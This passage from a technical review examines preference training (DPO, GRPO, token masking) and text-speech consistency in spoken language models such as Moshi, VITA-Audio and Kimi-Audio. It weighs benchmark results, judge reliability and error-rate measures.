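The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is the same for every token in the pair. If the rejected reply has "seventeen" in its text and the voice says it clearly, DPO on all tokens makes the correct sounds for that written word less likely. Over many pairs, this could not only add noise but also teach the model to read its own text less accurately.

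### Moshi with and without its audio tokens

Wu and colleagues tested both options on Moshi with 93,490 preference pairs from live conversations. For privacy, they discarded the users' recordings and used text-to-speech to recreate them from the transcripts with the original timing. The rejected reply has a content problem in 73% of the pairs and only a timing problem in the rest.

Their main loss is DPO on the text stream, with each log-ratio divided by the length of the reply:

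$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log \frac{\pi^T_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^T_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log \frac{\pi^T_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi^T_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi^T$ is the probability of the text stream given the conversation so far and both speakers' audio, so the audio is context but the loss doesn't score it.

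They compared this with three losses that also train on Moshi's audio tokens. The "joint" version adds the text and audio log-ratios before applying $\sigma$. The "separate" version uses one DPO loss for text and another for audio. The "next-token" version keeps DPO for the text and trains the audio by next-token prediction, as in SFT.

| Training | Spoken questions | ALERT | XSTest | Safety average |
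|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| DPO on text | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| DPO on text and audio, joint | 35.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 69.7 |
| DPO on text and audio, separate | 35.3 | 81.6 | 58.2 | 69.9 |
| DPO on text, next-token on audio | 34.3 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 78.3 |

The first column averages accuracy on three sets of spoken questions. ALERT contains harmful requests, while XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that the model should answer.

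Scoring the audio with DPO removed the entire benefit, leaving Moshi slightly below its untrained level on both questions and safety. Using separate losses for text and audio made no real difference. That counts against the idea that the audio terms cause the harm by outweighing the text terms inside $\sigma$, because separate losses would prevent this.

The next-token version's question score is hard to explain by preferences alone. It is the lowest, even though the version's audio loss doesn't compare replies. This version also has the highest safety score, which is the best argument in this study for training on audio. But the lead is half a point, and changing $\beta$ alone moved the safety score by 1.5 points. The lead also comes entirely from XSTest, and the ALERT score was a point lower than with text alone.

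Wu and colleagues suggest that audio didn't help because they built the preferred replies to have better content and timing, which doesn't guarantee better sound. Other choices mattered about as much as the mask. For example, DPO on text without length normalization scored only 36.2 on questions, almost the same as no training.

Better wording also seems to explain only part of the gain from text-only training. Training only on pairs that differ in content but not timing raised the question score to 36.7 and lowered the safety score to 67.7. Training only on pairs in which Moshi had stayed silent raised the scores to 39.4 and 77.2, about as high as training on all the data. In those pairs the preferred reply contains an answer and the rejected one is all padding, so Moshi learns both to answer and what to say. There were also more than twice as many of these pairs as of the content pairs.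 The model trained on them hardly paused, however, producing 88.5 words before it reached 20 padding tokens.

The mask didn't fully preserve the voice either. After training on the content pairs alone, Moshi handled silence less well and occasionally made noises. Early experiments also suggested that training could diverge when the audio in the pairs came from a very different voice, since the text probabilities depend on that audio. The study's human raters worked from transcripts, so they didn't compare how Moshi sounded after training with the different losses.

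### Masked DPO in Step-Audio-AQAA

StepFun's Step-Audio Team also began with DPO on all tokens. As the team reports in *Step-Audio-AQAA*, the model's text and speech then stopped matching in places. The team suspected that DPO had partly damaged the model's ability to generate speech tokens, and it masked them in later runs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[y^+_t \notin A] \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid c^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t \mid c^+_t)} - \beta \sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[y^-_t \notin A] \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid c^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t \mid c^-_t)}\right)\right]$$

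$A$ is the set of speech tokens, and $c_t$ is everything before token $t$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a text token and 0 for a speech token, so in a ten-second reply from this model it removes about 417 terms and keeps 30 to 40.

If DPO penalizes correct readings of rejected text, one would expect a mismatch between text and speech. But the team gives no scores for DPO with and without the mask, so the evidence is what its engineers noticed rather than a measured effect.

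The finished model doesn't supply the missing evidence, because it contains very little of the preference training. The team averaged the weights of three models, two from successive stages of SFT ($W_1$ and $W_2$) and one from masked DPO. DPO started from $W_1$, so its weights are $W_1 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change that DPO made:

$$W = \frac{5W_1 + 5W_2 + (W_1 + \Delta)}{11} = \frac{6W_1 + 5W_2 + \Delta}{11}$$

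Only one eleventh of the change remains. The model's high ratings from human listeners are therefore weak evidence for masked DPO.

### DPO and GRPO on VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio

In WavAlign, the broadest comparison, Chen and colleagues trained the interleaved model VITA-Audio and the parallel model Kimi-Audio on 13,510 examples. The table shows average scores on OpenAudioBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning, average scores for expressive speech on VStyle, and scores on AdvBench, which measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

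| Model and training | Knowledge and reasoning | Expressiveness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VITA-Audio**, untrained | 55.0 | 2.55 | 94.1 |
| SFT | 50.7 | 2.59 | 99.2 |
| DPO, all tokens | 35.1 | 1.22 | 65.0 |
| DPO, text tokens | 54.4 | 2.56 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 55.4 | 2.43 | 96.3 |
| GRPO, text tokens | 56.2 | 2.56 | 96.3 |
| SFT mixed with GRPO on text | 57.6 | 2.91 | 97.1 |
| **Kimi-Audio**, untrained | 69.1 | 2.56 | 100.0 |
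| SFT | 64.9 | 2.71 | 100.0 |
| DPO, all tokens | 61.8 | 1.70 | 88.5 |
| GRPO, all tokens | 69.2 | 2.65 | 100.0 |
| SFT mixed with GRPO on text | 70.8 | 2.90 | 99.5 |

After DPO on all tokens, VITA-Audio lost 20 points on knowledge and reasoning, and its empathy score fell from 4.01 to 1.05. Masking the speech tokens prevented nearly all of these losses. With GRPO, masking improved knowledge and reasoning by less than a point and expressiveness by 0.13.

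Kimi-Audio is the clearest counterexample to the claim that scoring speech tokens does harm. GRPO on all tokens left its knowledge and refusals intact and slightly improved its expressiveness. But this result doesn't show that speech tokens should be scored, because Chen and colleagues report no text-only GRPO for Kimi-Audio. Their mixed method did better than GRPO on all tokens, but it also adds SFT, so the improvement may not come from the mask.

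GRPO may be safer because its updates are smaller. Chen and colleagues measured how much each method changed the probability of every token in a fixed reply. SFT caused large shifts across the whole reply, while the preference methods caused smaller, more local ones. GRPO also limits the size of its updates, whereas DPO keeps training on the same rejected replies. A method that barely changes the probabilities of speech tokens will do little to damage or improve the speech.

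The mask is not enough to protect safety. DPO on text tokens still cut VITA-Audio's refusal score from 94.1 to 71.3, a loss of about 23 points, compared with 29 for DPO on all tokens. Only 74 of the 13,510 examples came from the two sets of unsafe questions, but scarce safety data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GRPO raised the score to 96.3. Training for conversational behavior can also weaken safety. Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to Moshi in *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, and they caution in their model card, *moshika rl seamless*, that the conversational style of the training data can affect safety.

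VITA-Audio's expressiveness scores show that text-only training can improve a model's wording but not its voice. DPO on text raised the empathy score from 4.01 to 4.38, which a model can do by choosing kinder words. The score for acoustic attributes, which depends on the voice, fell from 2.26 to 2.03.

### Judges rank meaning better than sound

Scoring speech tokens in preference training requires a judge that can tell good delivery from bad. To test whether AI judges can, Chen and colleagues sampled about eight replies from each model to each of 40 prompts. People rated every reply from 1 to 5 for meaning, using only the transcript, and separately for sound, using only the audio. Five AI judges rated the same replies.

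The table shows how closely each judge's ranking of the replies to a prompt matched the human ranking. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. This is the relevant test because both GRPO and DPO compare replies to the same prompt.

| Judge | VITA-Audio, meaning | VITA-Audio, sound | Kimi-Audio, meaning | Kimi-Audio, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
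| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

On VITA-Audio, the reward model Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings of sound were almost unrelated to what people heard, so any reward for better delivery was close to random.

A model's replies to one prompt differ less in sound than in meaning, which makes them harder to rank by sound and may explain some of the judges' errors. On VITA-Audio, the human ratings had a variance of 1.07 for meaning and 0.39 for sound. On Kimi-Audio, the variances were closer, at 0.91 and 0.51, and every judge ranked sound more accurately than on VITA-Audio. This may partly explain why GRPO on all tokens did not harm Kimi-Audio.

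Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better-calibrated audio judge might change their results, and their table supports this possibility. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Kimi-Audio's sound about as reliably as Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked VITA-Audio's meaning (0.51 and 0.50), and the latter was reliable enough for GRPO on text to bring small gains. An obvious next experiment would be to repeat GRPO on Kimi-Audio's speech tokens with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

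### What the gradients show

Chen and colleagues also computed the text and speech gradients separately, using two backward passes, and compared their sizes and directions. Under the preference losses, the text gradient was much larger than the speech gradient. The cosine of the angle between them averaged close to zero but varied widely from step to step.

The cosine matters because it predicts how a step on one kind of token affects the other. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to lower the text loss, the speech loss changes by about

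$$\Delta \mathcal{L}^{(S)} \approx -\eta\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{(T)} \rVert\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{(S)} \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. With a cosine of zero, the speech loss stays the same. So text updates neither help nor hurt the speech on average, although a single step can do either. Improving the words won't improve the voice for free.

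Chen and colleagues conclude that preference training gives the speech tokens weak, noisy updates, which add up until they disturb the rhythm and tone of the voice. The gradients alone don't prove this. Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is unsurprising. It also isn't obvious how such a small speech gradient could damage VITA-Audio so badly under DPO, though it could if the voice depends on finely balanced probabilities. The model's worse scores after DPO are much stronger evidence than the cosine.

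### Mixing SFT with GRPO

The mask leaves speech tokens with no training signal of their own, so Chen and colleagues mix GRPO on text with SFT on all tokens. At each step, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{(T)}_{\text{GRPO}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the scores $R$ of the four replies in the group:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = 0.8 \cdot \sigma\big(k(R_{\max} - 3)\big) \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{4}$$

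The middle factor is high when at least one reply is better than acceptable, and $k$ sets how sharply it rises. The last factor is high when the replies differ clearly. Suppose the scores are 5, 4, 2 and 1, and $k$ is 1. The best reply gives a factor of 0.88 and the variance of 2.5 gives 0.63, so $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ is 0.44. If all four replies score 3, $\lambda_{\text{raw}}$ is zero and the step is pure SFT. To avoid sudden swings, each new $\lambda$ is 0.9 times the previous value plus 0.1 times the raw one. In training, $\lambda$ started at 0.1 to 0.2 and settled between 0.35 and 0.55.

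Real differences between replies and noise in the judge's scores both raise the variance, so this gate can't separate them. For $\lambda$ to stay above 0.35, the variance has to average at least 1.75. Human ratings of the untrained models varied by only about 1 on meaning and less on sound.

The next table shows the most controlled test of the mask, since every version uses VITA-Audio with the same data and training budget. The reasoning score is the average of four parts of VoiceBench. Before preference training, the model scores 51.9 for reasoning and 2.55 for expressiveness.

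| Tokens that GRPO scores | Weighting | Reasoning | Expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fixed, half and half | 48.7 | 2.48 |
| Text | Fixed, half and half | 52.6 | 2.60 |
| All | Gated | 48.8 | 2.50 |
| Text | Gated | 55.2 | 2.92 |
| Text | Gated, without smoothing | 53.2 | 2.53 |

When training includes SFT, masking speech tokens out of GRPO raises the reasoning score by 4 to 6 points. Without SFT, the gain on the same four tests was only about one point, from 52.0 with GRPO on all tokens to 53.1 with GRPO on text tokens alone. Perhaps SFT and GRPO pull the speech tokens in different directions when both score them. Tuning matters about as much as the mask, since very heavy smoothing lowered the reasoning score to 51.0, below that of the untrained model.

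In a blind comparison, listeners preferred the gated version to the untrained VITA-Audio on 69% of 80 items and the untrained model on 18%. This human check matters because VStyle's judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also supplied the training rewards. But the listeners didn't compare text-only training with training on all tokens, so the evidence for that comparison comes only from automatic evaluation.

### Rewards about meaning on tokens that carry sound

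The usual explanation for these results is that the reward is about meaning, but most of the tokens it trains carry sound. WavAlign is a less clear example of this mismatch than it seems, because its preference pairs are based on an average of a score for meaning and a score for sound. Still, replies vary more in meaning than in sound. If the judge's scores were spread like the human scores, and the two scores are independent, meaning would account for about 73% of the variation in that average for VITA-Audio.

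If the mismatch is the problem, preference training on speech tokens should work when the reward is about sound. It did in *JoyVoice*, for example, where DPO on speech tokens lowered error rates. It should also work when the reward is about meaning and the speech tokens carry meaning, as it did for the textless model in *Align-SLM*. The four-reward experiment by Arora, Tian and colleagues also fits this explanation, because adding speech terms to the pairs about meaning brought no gain.

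The mismatch should also do harm in the other direction, when a reward for timing trains tokens that carry words. *ASPIRin* (Hsiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Moshi with a reward that depended only on whether Moshi answered promptly and avoided talking over the user. With ordinary GRPO on the text tokens, GPT-4o's rating of Moshi's answers after an interruption fell from 3.89 to 3.25, and Moshi sometimes got stuck repeating phrases such as "you know". Hsiao and colleagues then grouped the vocabulary into two actions, speaking and staying silent, and applied the reward only to that choice. With this method the rating was 3.73, and the share of repeated two-word sequences was 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for ordinary GRPO. Neither loss included speech tokens, so scoring the wrong decisions can do harm even when training uses only text tokens.

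Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HiPLEX*, took this further by splitting the probability of each word in Moshi's text stream in two:

$$\pi_\theta(w_t \mid s_t) = \pi_\theta(\text{word} \mid s_t)\;\pi_\theta(w_t \mid s_t, \text{word})$$

The first factor is the probability of producing a word rather than padding at this step, and the second is the probability of this particular word. Rewards for timing train the first factor, and a judge's score for meaning trains the second. For example, a late answer counts against the steps Moshi spent waiting, not the words that followed.

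The choice of steps was essential. When Jung and colleagues applied the timing rewards to the steps chosen by their rule, Moshi took its turn every time. When they applied the rewards to the same number of steps chosen at random, Moshi almost stopped talking and took its turn only 6.7% of the time.

But directing the reward to the right decisions didn't protect the others. When Jung and colleagues removed the reward for meaning and trained only the timing factor, the rating of Moshi's answers fell from 3.77 before training to 2.33. With both rewards, it rose to 4.08. Both factors use the same weights, so training one can damage the other. Hsiao and colleagues saw much less damage from timing rewards alone, possibly because they trained for 3 epochs and Jung and colleagues for 100. Either way, a model needs some training signal for whatever it has to keep, and in WavAlign, SFT provides that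 signal for the voice.

The mismatch can't explain everything, because training on audio tokens can hurt performance even without a reward. Next-token prediction on audio gave Moshi its lowest question score. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes the same effect in pretraining. With the best data, leaving audio tokens out of the loss raised accuracy on spoken questions from 42.4% to 51.8%. The paper's explanation is that text and audio compete within small models. However, a model trained without loss on audio tokens can listen but can't speak.

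If a model's words and its sound compete for the same weights, a developer can give the sound separate weights, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) did in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*.

Li and colleagues first use GRPO to train the model's timing, only in short windows around events such as interruptions and changes of turn. They then train only the speech generation module with SFT, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They report better timing, with comparable scores on factual questions and reasoning.

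Better judges would strengthen the case for scoring speech tokens directly. *SDiaReward* (2026) trains a reward model for spoken dialogue on 11,000 preference pairs, with 200 hours of paired speech. The reward model in *ParaS2S* (2025) takes audio of both the user's question and the reply, and scores the reply against a guideline. *ParaS2S* first trains Kimi-Audio with SFT to respond to the user's speaking style, then improves it with GRPO using those scores. This reward at least partly measures delivery, so it suits speech tokens better than a score for factual accuracy.

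Developers could also give speech tokens different weights in training. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes training two contrasting models, one toward good recordings and one toward bad ones. Each token's weight depends on the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign it, kept within fixed limits. If a recording of "There are sixteen ounces in a pound" goes wrong only at "sixteen", most of the correction can fall on the roughly 50 tokens for that word. The method was built for text-to-speech, where the words are fixed. In an end-to-end model, it would still need a judge that can tell whether the word itself was wrong or the voice said it badly.

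## Whether the voice says what the text says

Aligning or filtering the text plan protects users only if the voice then speaks that text. Preference training can make the speech differ from the text, as StepFun's team suspected after DPO on speech tokens, but the two can also differ without such training.

A reply has word consistency if the voice speaks exactly the words in the text plan. It has delivery consistency if the tone, pace and emphasis fit those words and the situation. A voice that reads "I'm so sorry to hear that" in the tone of an advertisement has word consistency but not delivery consistency. A reply can have both and still be incorrect, for example if the model writes "seventeen ounces" and says it clearly when the correct amount is different.

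### Transcribing the voice

The usual test of word consistency is a round trip. A speech recognizer transcribes the reply, and a program finds the smallest number of edits that turn the text plan into the transcript. If the text plan has $N$ words and the edits are $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Both can exceed 100%, because a transcript can contain any number of insertions.

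The test measures the recognizer along with the voice, so it sometimes counts errors that the voice didn't make, such as when the recognizer transcribes a spoken "sixteen" as "16". *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) warns that this can overstate errors in numbers. Words that sound alike cause the same problem. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that people gave high ratings to many synthetic speech clips with a nonzero WER. Its check used two recognizers and kept the lower WER for each clip, which discards many errors that only one of them made.

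Recognizers can also hide real errors, which is worse for safety. They use context to guess what a speaker said, so they can write the right word when the voice said the wrong one. In one example from *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News* (Luo and Wan, 2026), the voice read the snooker score 13-11 as a range, "from thirteen to eleven", but the transcript still showed a normal score. Luo and Wan chose 110 news items likely to cause such errors and judged the audio before looking at any transcript. The voice misread 55 of them, and for 46 of those at least one recognizer setup produced the correct text.

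That proportion is not a general rate, because Luo and Wan picked some items for their suspiciously clean transcripts. The results also depend heavily on the recognizer. On 97 recordings with hidden errors, from two text-to-speech systems, Qwen3-ASR wrote the correct form in 40 cases and Paraformer in two. Context seems to be part of the cause. When Luo and Wan transcribed the misread phrase on its own, 18 of the 46 hidden errors appeared.

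A developer who wants to catch "sixty" spoken in place of "sixteen" should therefore transcribe numbers in short clips, with a recognizer that relies less on context. Keeping the lower of two recognizers' error rates makes the mistake easier to miss, because it is hidden if either recognizer guesses the intended word.

### One missing "not"

Even with a perfect transcript, WER counts every word equally. Suppose a user asks about two medicines and the text plan is "Both of these are common painkillers that most pharmacies sell without a prescription, and you should not take them together." If the voice drops "not" from these 20 words, the WER is 5% and the advice is the opposite of what the model wrote. If the voice keeps "not" but adds "well" and "um", the WER is 10% and the advice is unchanged.

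WER therefore gives the dangerous reply a better score than the harmless one. In a test of 100 replies of this length, the missing "not" would raise the overall WER by 0.05 percentage points, too little to notice.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMART*, found a real case among transcripts of TED talks. One recognizer turned "you have not changed the story" into "you have changed the story", for a WER of 8.33% on the full sentence. Another kept the "not" but added "uh" and "well", and scored 16.67%. They propose the semantic impact error rate, which keeps WER's denominator but counts only the edits in passages where the meaning changed. It gives these two transcripts 8.33% and zero, and would give 5% and zero for the painkiller advice.

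To determine which passages count, a language model answers a fixed set of questions about each mismatch, with the surrounding sentences as context, and fixed rules turn its answers into a label. Against the majority vote of five human annotators, this method had an F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of 0.843, compared with 0.745 for asking a language model directly. The new measure can change which system looks better. Of two commercial recognizers, the one with fewer word errors (9.64% compared with 11.13%) had slightly more errors that changed the meaning (3.60% compared with 3.42%).

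*Beyond WER* (2026) defines a negation error rate for medical conversations. This is the share of conversations in which at least one clinically relevant item flips between present and absent, such as from "fever" to "no fever". Both measures test recognizers, but a developer could apply them to a voice assistant by using the text plan as the reference. They would still miss any speech error that doesn't appear in the recognizer's transcript.

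### How small a talker can be

The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* applies the round-trip test to a thinker-talker model with only about 0.1 billion active parameters. The recognizer Qwen3-ASR-Flash transcribes the talker's audio, and the score is the transcript's CER against the thinker's text. The report compares talkers of three widths (the number of values in each internal vector). The model has two versions, a dense one that uses all its weights for every token and a mixture of experts that uses only some of them.

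| Talker width | CER, dense | CER, mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 512 | 17.5% | 12.7% |
| 384 | 27.7% | 32.8% |

Going from the widest talker to the narrowest removes 23% of the dense model's parameters and triples its error rate. The thinker has already chosen the words, but the talker still has to pick eight codes for each frame of sound, all from the same internal vector, and a narrow vector leaves less room to tell them apart.

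The trend is clear, although individual scores look noisy. In the mixture-of-experts model, the 512-wide talker did much better on short answers than the 768-wide one (7.1% compared with 20.8%, where lower is better).

How closely the speech matches the text also depends on which of the thinker's layers the talker takes as input. The Chinese character 地 is pronounced "de" or "di" depending on the sentence, much as "lead" has two pronunciations in English. An early layer doesn't yet encode enough context to determine which is right. The last layer is specialized for choosing the next word, so it carries less reliable information about sound. MiniMind-O's talker uses a middle layer, and using a layer that was too deep raised the character error rate (CER).

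The report then compares MiniMind-O with two larger open models, Mini-Omni and Mini-Omni2, on 20 English questions that each call for one short sentence. Most of the large gap between MiniMind-O and the other two comes from a single question about the speed of light, whose answer contains the number 299,792,458. If the recognizer writes this number out in words, the transcript is much longer than the text even when the voice is right. MiniMind-O's CER on that question was 141%. The last two columns give the averages over the other 19 questions, calculated from the published scores.

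| Model | Parameters | CER | WER | CER without that question | WER without that question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-Omni | 0.5 billion | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Mini-Omni2 | 0.5 billion | 3.7% | 4.3% | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| MiniMind-O | 0.1 billion | 9.6% | 9.7% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Without the question about the speed of light, MiniMind-O has a lower WER than Mini-Omni2, although 19 questions are too few to rank the models. The report describes medium-length English answers as MiniMind-O's most visible weak point, but in this comparison the speed-of-light question accounts for about 97% of the character error in that group.

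The test also compares each model's speech with its own text, so a model that writes "extremely fast" has less to get wrong than one that writes nine digits. Giving every model the same sentences to speak would test the voice more fairly, but it would no longer measure how the model behaves in conversation.

### How ARIA keeps the text ahead

Some number errors don't come from the recognizer. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* attributes some of these, along with skipped words, to the different rates of text and speech tokens. "I was in a bit of a rush" has about as many text tokens as words, and a speaker can say it in just over a second. A long number might have about as many text tokens but take several times as long to say.

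Some talkers alternate text and speech tokens in a fixed ratio, such as five text tokens followed by 15 speech tokens, which suits average speech. When a passage is faster or slower than average, the text and speech no longer line up, and the talker has to infer which word it has reached. If it gets this wrong, it can skip or repeat a word. Developers can instead mark where each word starts and ends in the training recordings, but that requires a separate alignment tool.

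The ratio limit in Qwen3.5-Omni's talker, called Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment (ARIA), needs neither. Let $T$ and $S$ be the numbers of text and speech tokens in the whole item, and let $T_k$ and $S_k$ be the numbers among its first $k$ tokens. At every point, the sequence must satisfy

$$\frac{S_k}{T_k} \le \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{S_k}{S} \le \frac{T_k}{T}$$

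The second form means that the share of the speech produced so far may not exceed the share of the text. If a reply has eight text tokens and 32 speech tokens, the sequence may contain up to eight speech tokens after two text tokens, and up to 16 after four. The text can run any distance ahead of the speech. Because each item has its own ratio, the rule adapts to slow speakers and to languages that need many text tokens for a short stretch of speech.

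The rule works on averages, so it can't guarantee that every word comes before its sound. In "The speed of light in a vacuum is 299,792,458 meters per second", the words before the number might make up 40% of the text but only a quarter of the speech. After those words, the rule alone would let the speech reach 40%, which is well into the number, before the number's text is in the sequence. Letting the text run further ahead would prevent this, but ARIA only permits that and doesn't require it.

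### Accuracy of written and spoken answers

Another way to test the voice is to check whether a model's answers are still correct when spoken. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracy on two sets of general-knowledge questions, Web Questions and TriviaQA. The model hears each question and answers in text or in speech. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

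| Model | Written answers | Spoken answers | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 35.7% | 21.2% | 14.5 |
| LUCY | 28.2% | 24.3% | 3.9 |
| VITA-Audio | 45.5% | 42.2% | 3.3 |
| Ao and colleagues' model, answering directly | 36.7% | 34.1% | 2.6 |
| The same, with silent reasoning first | 42.3% | 39.8% | 2.5 |
| The same, thinking aloud | 42.3% | 39.5% | 2.8 |

GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio are both interleaved models, but GLM-4-Voice loses over four times as many points as VITA-Audio when it speaks, so an interleaved design doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. In the thinker-talker model that Ao and colleagues trained, reasoning before answering improves the answer but doesn't seem to make it harder to say, since the model loses about the same amount with or without reasoning.

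Like GLM-4-Voice, the voice model MinMo scores much lower when it speaks its answers than when it writes them. *DiffuSpeech* (2026) reports losses of 12.7 to 15.1 points on three benchmarks. The paper's own model averages 57.6% in writing and 50.6% in speech over four benchmarks.

Misreading is only one possible cause of these losses. The test checks a transcript of the spoken answer, so if the speech recognizer misspells a name, the test marks a correct answer wrong. The model may also write different words when it has to produce speech. If GLM-4-Voice's written score comes from a run in which it produced only text, the text plan behind its spoken answers could be worse than that score suggests. A more useful test would score both the text plan and the transcript of the same spoken reply, to show whether an error was already in the text plan before the model spoke it.

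Ao and colleagues caution that models are hard to compare directly because their training data and test settings differ. Comparing a model's written score with its own spoken score avoids some of this difficulty, provided both scores describe the same model, which is doubtful for Moshi. Ao and colleagues list its accuracy on Web Questions as 26.6% in writing and 9.2% in speech, which would mean that it answers about two thirds fewer questions correctly when it speaks. But Wu and colleagues, who transcribed Moshi's spoken answers to the same set of questions, report 25.8% accuracy before any preference training, which is almost as high as the written score.

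The 25.8% figure is more believable than the 9.2%. Wu and colleagues also found that Moshi's speech differed from its own text in fewer than 6% of words, which is hard to reconcile with losing most of the answers. The two figures may describe different versions of Moshi, perhaps with and without its text stream. The 9.2% should not count as evidence that Moshi's voice differs from its text.

### Intended emotion and audible emotion

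A transcript doesn't record tone, so delivery needs its own tests. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmoOmni* that thinker-talker models lose emotional detail because the talker has to infer the right emotion from the thinker's hidden states. The thinker may correctly generate a reassuring reply that the talker then speaks without warmth.

Their model expresses the intended emotion as text. Its thinker, based on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, takes a video of a person speaking as input. It describes the person's emotion, infers what they want, plans how to respond and then writes the reply. A small language model turns the plan into an instruction for the voice, such as to sound playful and exaggerated, and the talker receives this instruction along with the reply.

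Gemini 2.5 Pro measured the gap by scoring from 0 to 2 how well the written emotional strategy suited the person in the video. It separately scored how well the sound of the reply suited them. The table gives results for three thinkers, all using EmoOmni's talker.

| Thinker | English, plan | English, voice | Chinese, plan | Chinese, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoOmni | 1.95 | 1.36 | 1.99 | 1.67 |
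| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 1.57 | 1.28 | 1.86 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.98 | 1.42 | 2.00 | 1.87 |

EmoOmni's voice scores well above that of Qwen2.5-Omni, which gets 0.93 in English and 1.20 in Chinese with its own talker. The table only partly supports Tian and colleagues' conclusion that their method effectively narrows the gap between intended and audible emotion, because EmoOmni has the largest gap of the three in both languages. Gemini rates its plans as nearly perfect, but much of their quality is lost in the voice. Gemini may also overrate these plans, since Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reasoning examples that EmoOmni trained on.

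In EmoOmni, better planning helped the voice more than a better talker did. On the Chinese test, removing the emotion analysis from the thinker's reasoning lowered the voice's score from 1.67 to 1.53. Replacing the talker with Llasa-3B, which can't follow instructions about emotion, lowered it only to 1.61. EmoOmni's talker, which can follow them, had only a slightly higher error rate than Llasa-3B (4.72% compared with 4.45%).

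Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, by contrast, avoid written instructions. A label such as "sad" covers a whole reply, while a speaker's expression can change from word to word. They argue that the hidden states already contain the intended expression, but in a form suited to predicting text. The problem is extracting it without changing the words.

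EmoAlign uses a model that recognizes emotion in speech to check whether the emotion in the voice matches the emotion in the reply's text. Qwen3-Omni, with 30 billion parameters, scores 25.0%, while SASLM, a 3-billion-parameter model from the team that created EmoAlign, scores 35.6%. Even GPT-4o-mini-TTS, a text-to-speech system that was given a description of the right emotion, scores only 45.0%, so a low score may partly reflect the measure itself.

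SASLM compresses the thinker's hidden states $H$ into a smaller signal $Z$, which then rescales and shifts the vector for each word. Write $F$ for the adjusted word vectors, $R$ for features of the user's voice and $Y^S$ for the speech tokens. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(Y^S \mid F, R)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(q(Z \mid H)\,\Vert\, p(Z)\right)$$

The expectation rewards the model for reproducing expressive recordings. The other term measures how far $Z$ departs from a fixed default pattern, which penalizes the information $Z$ carries, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The talker already receives the words, so encoding them in $Z$ would add to the penalty without helping to reproduce the recording. Training therefore pushes $Z$ toward what the words lack, such as emphasis and emotion. The default pattern also favors small changes from one word to the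 next, because a speaker's mood rarely changes abruptly mid-sentence.

The next table compares ways of passing the thinker's state to the voice. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated overall quality from 1 to 5.

| What the voice receives besides the words | WER | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the thinker | 3.61% | 4.17 |
| Hidden states added to the word vectors | 8.29% | 4.20 |
| Hidden states that rescale the word vectors | 6.50% | 4.22 |
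| Compressed signal that rescales the word vectors | 4.74% | 4.31 |

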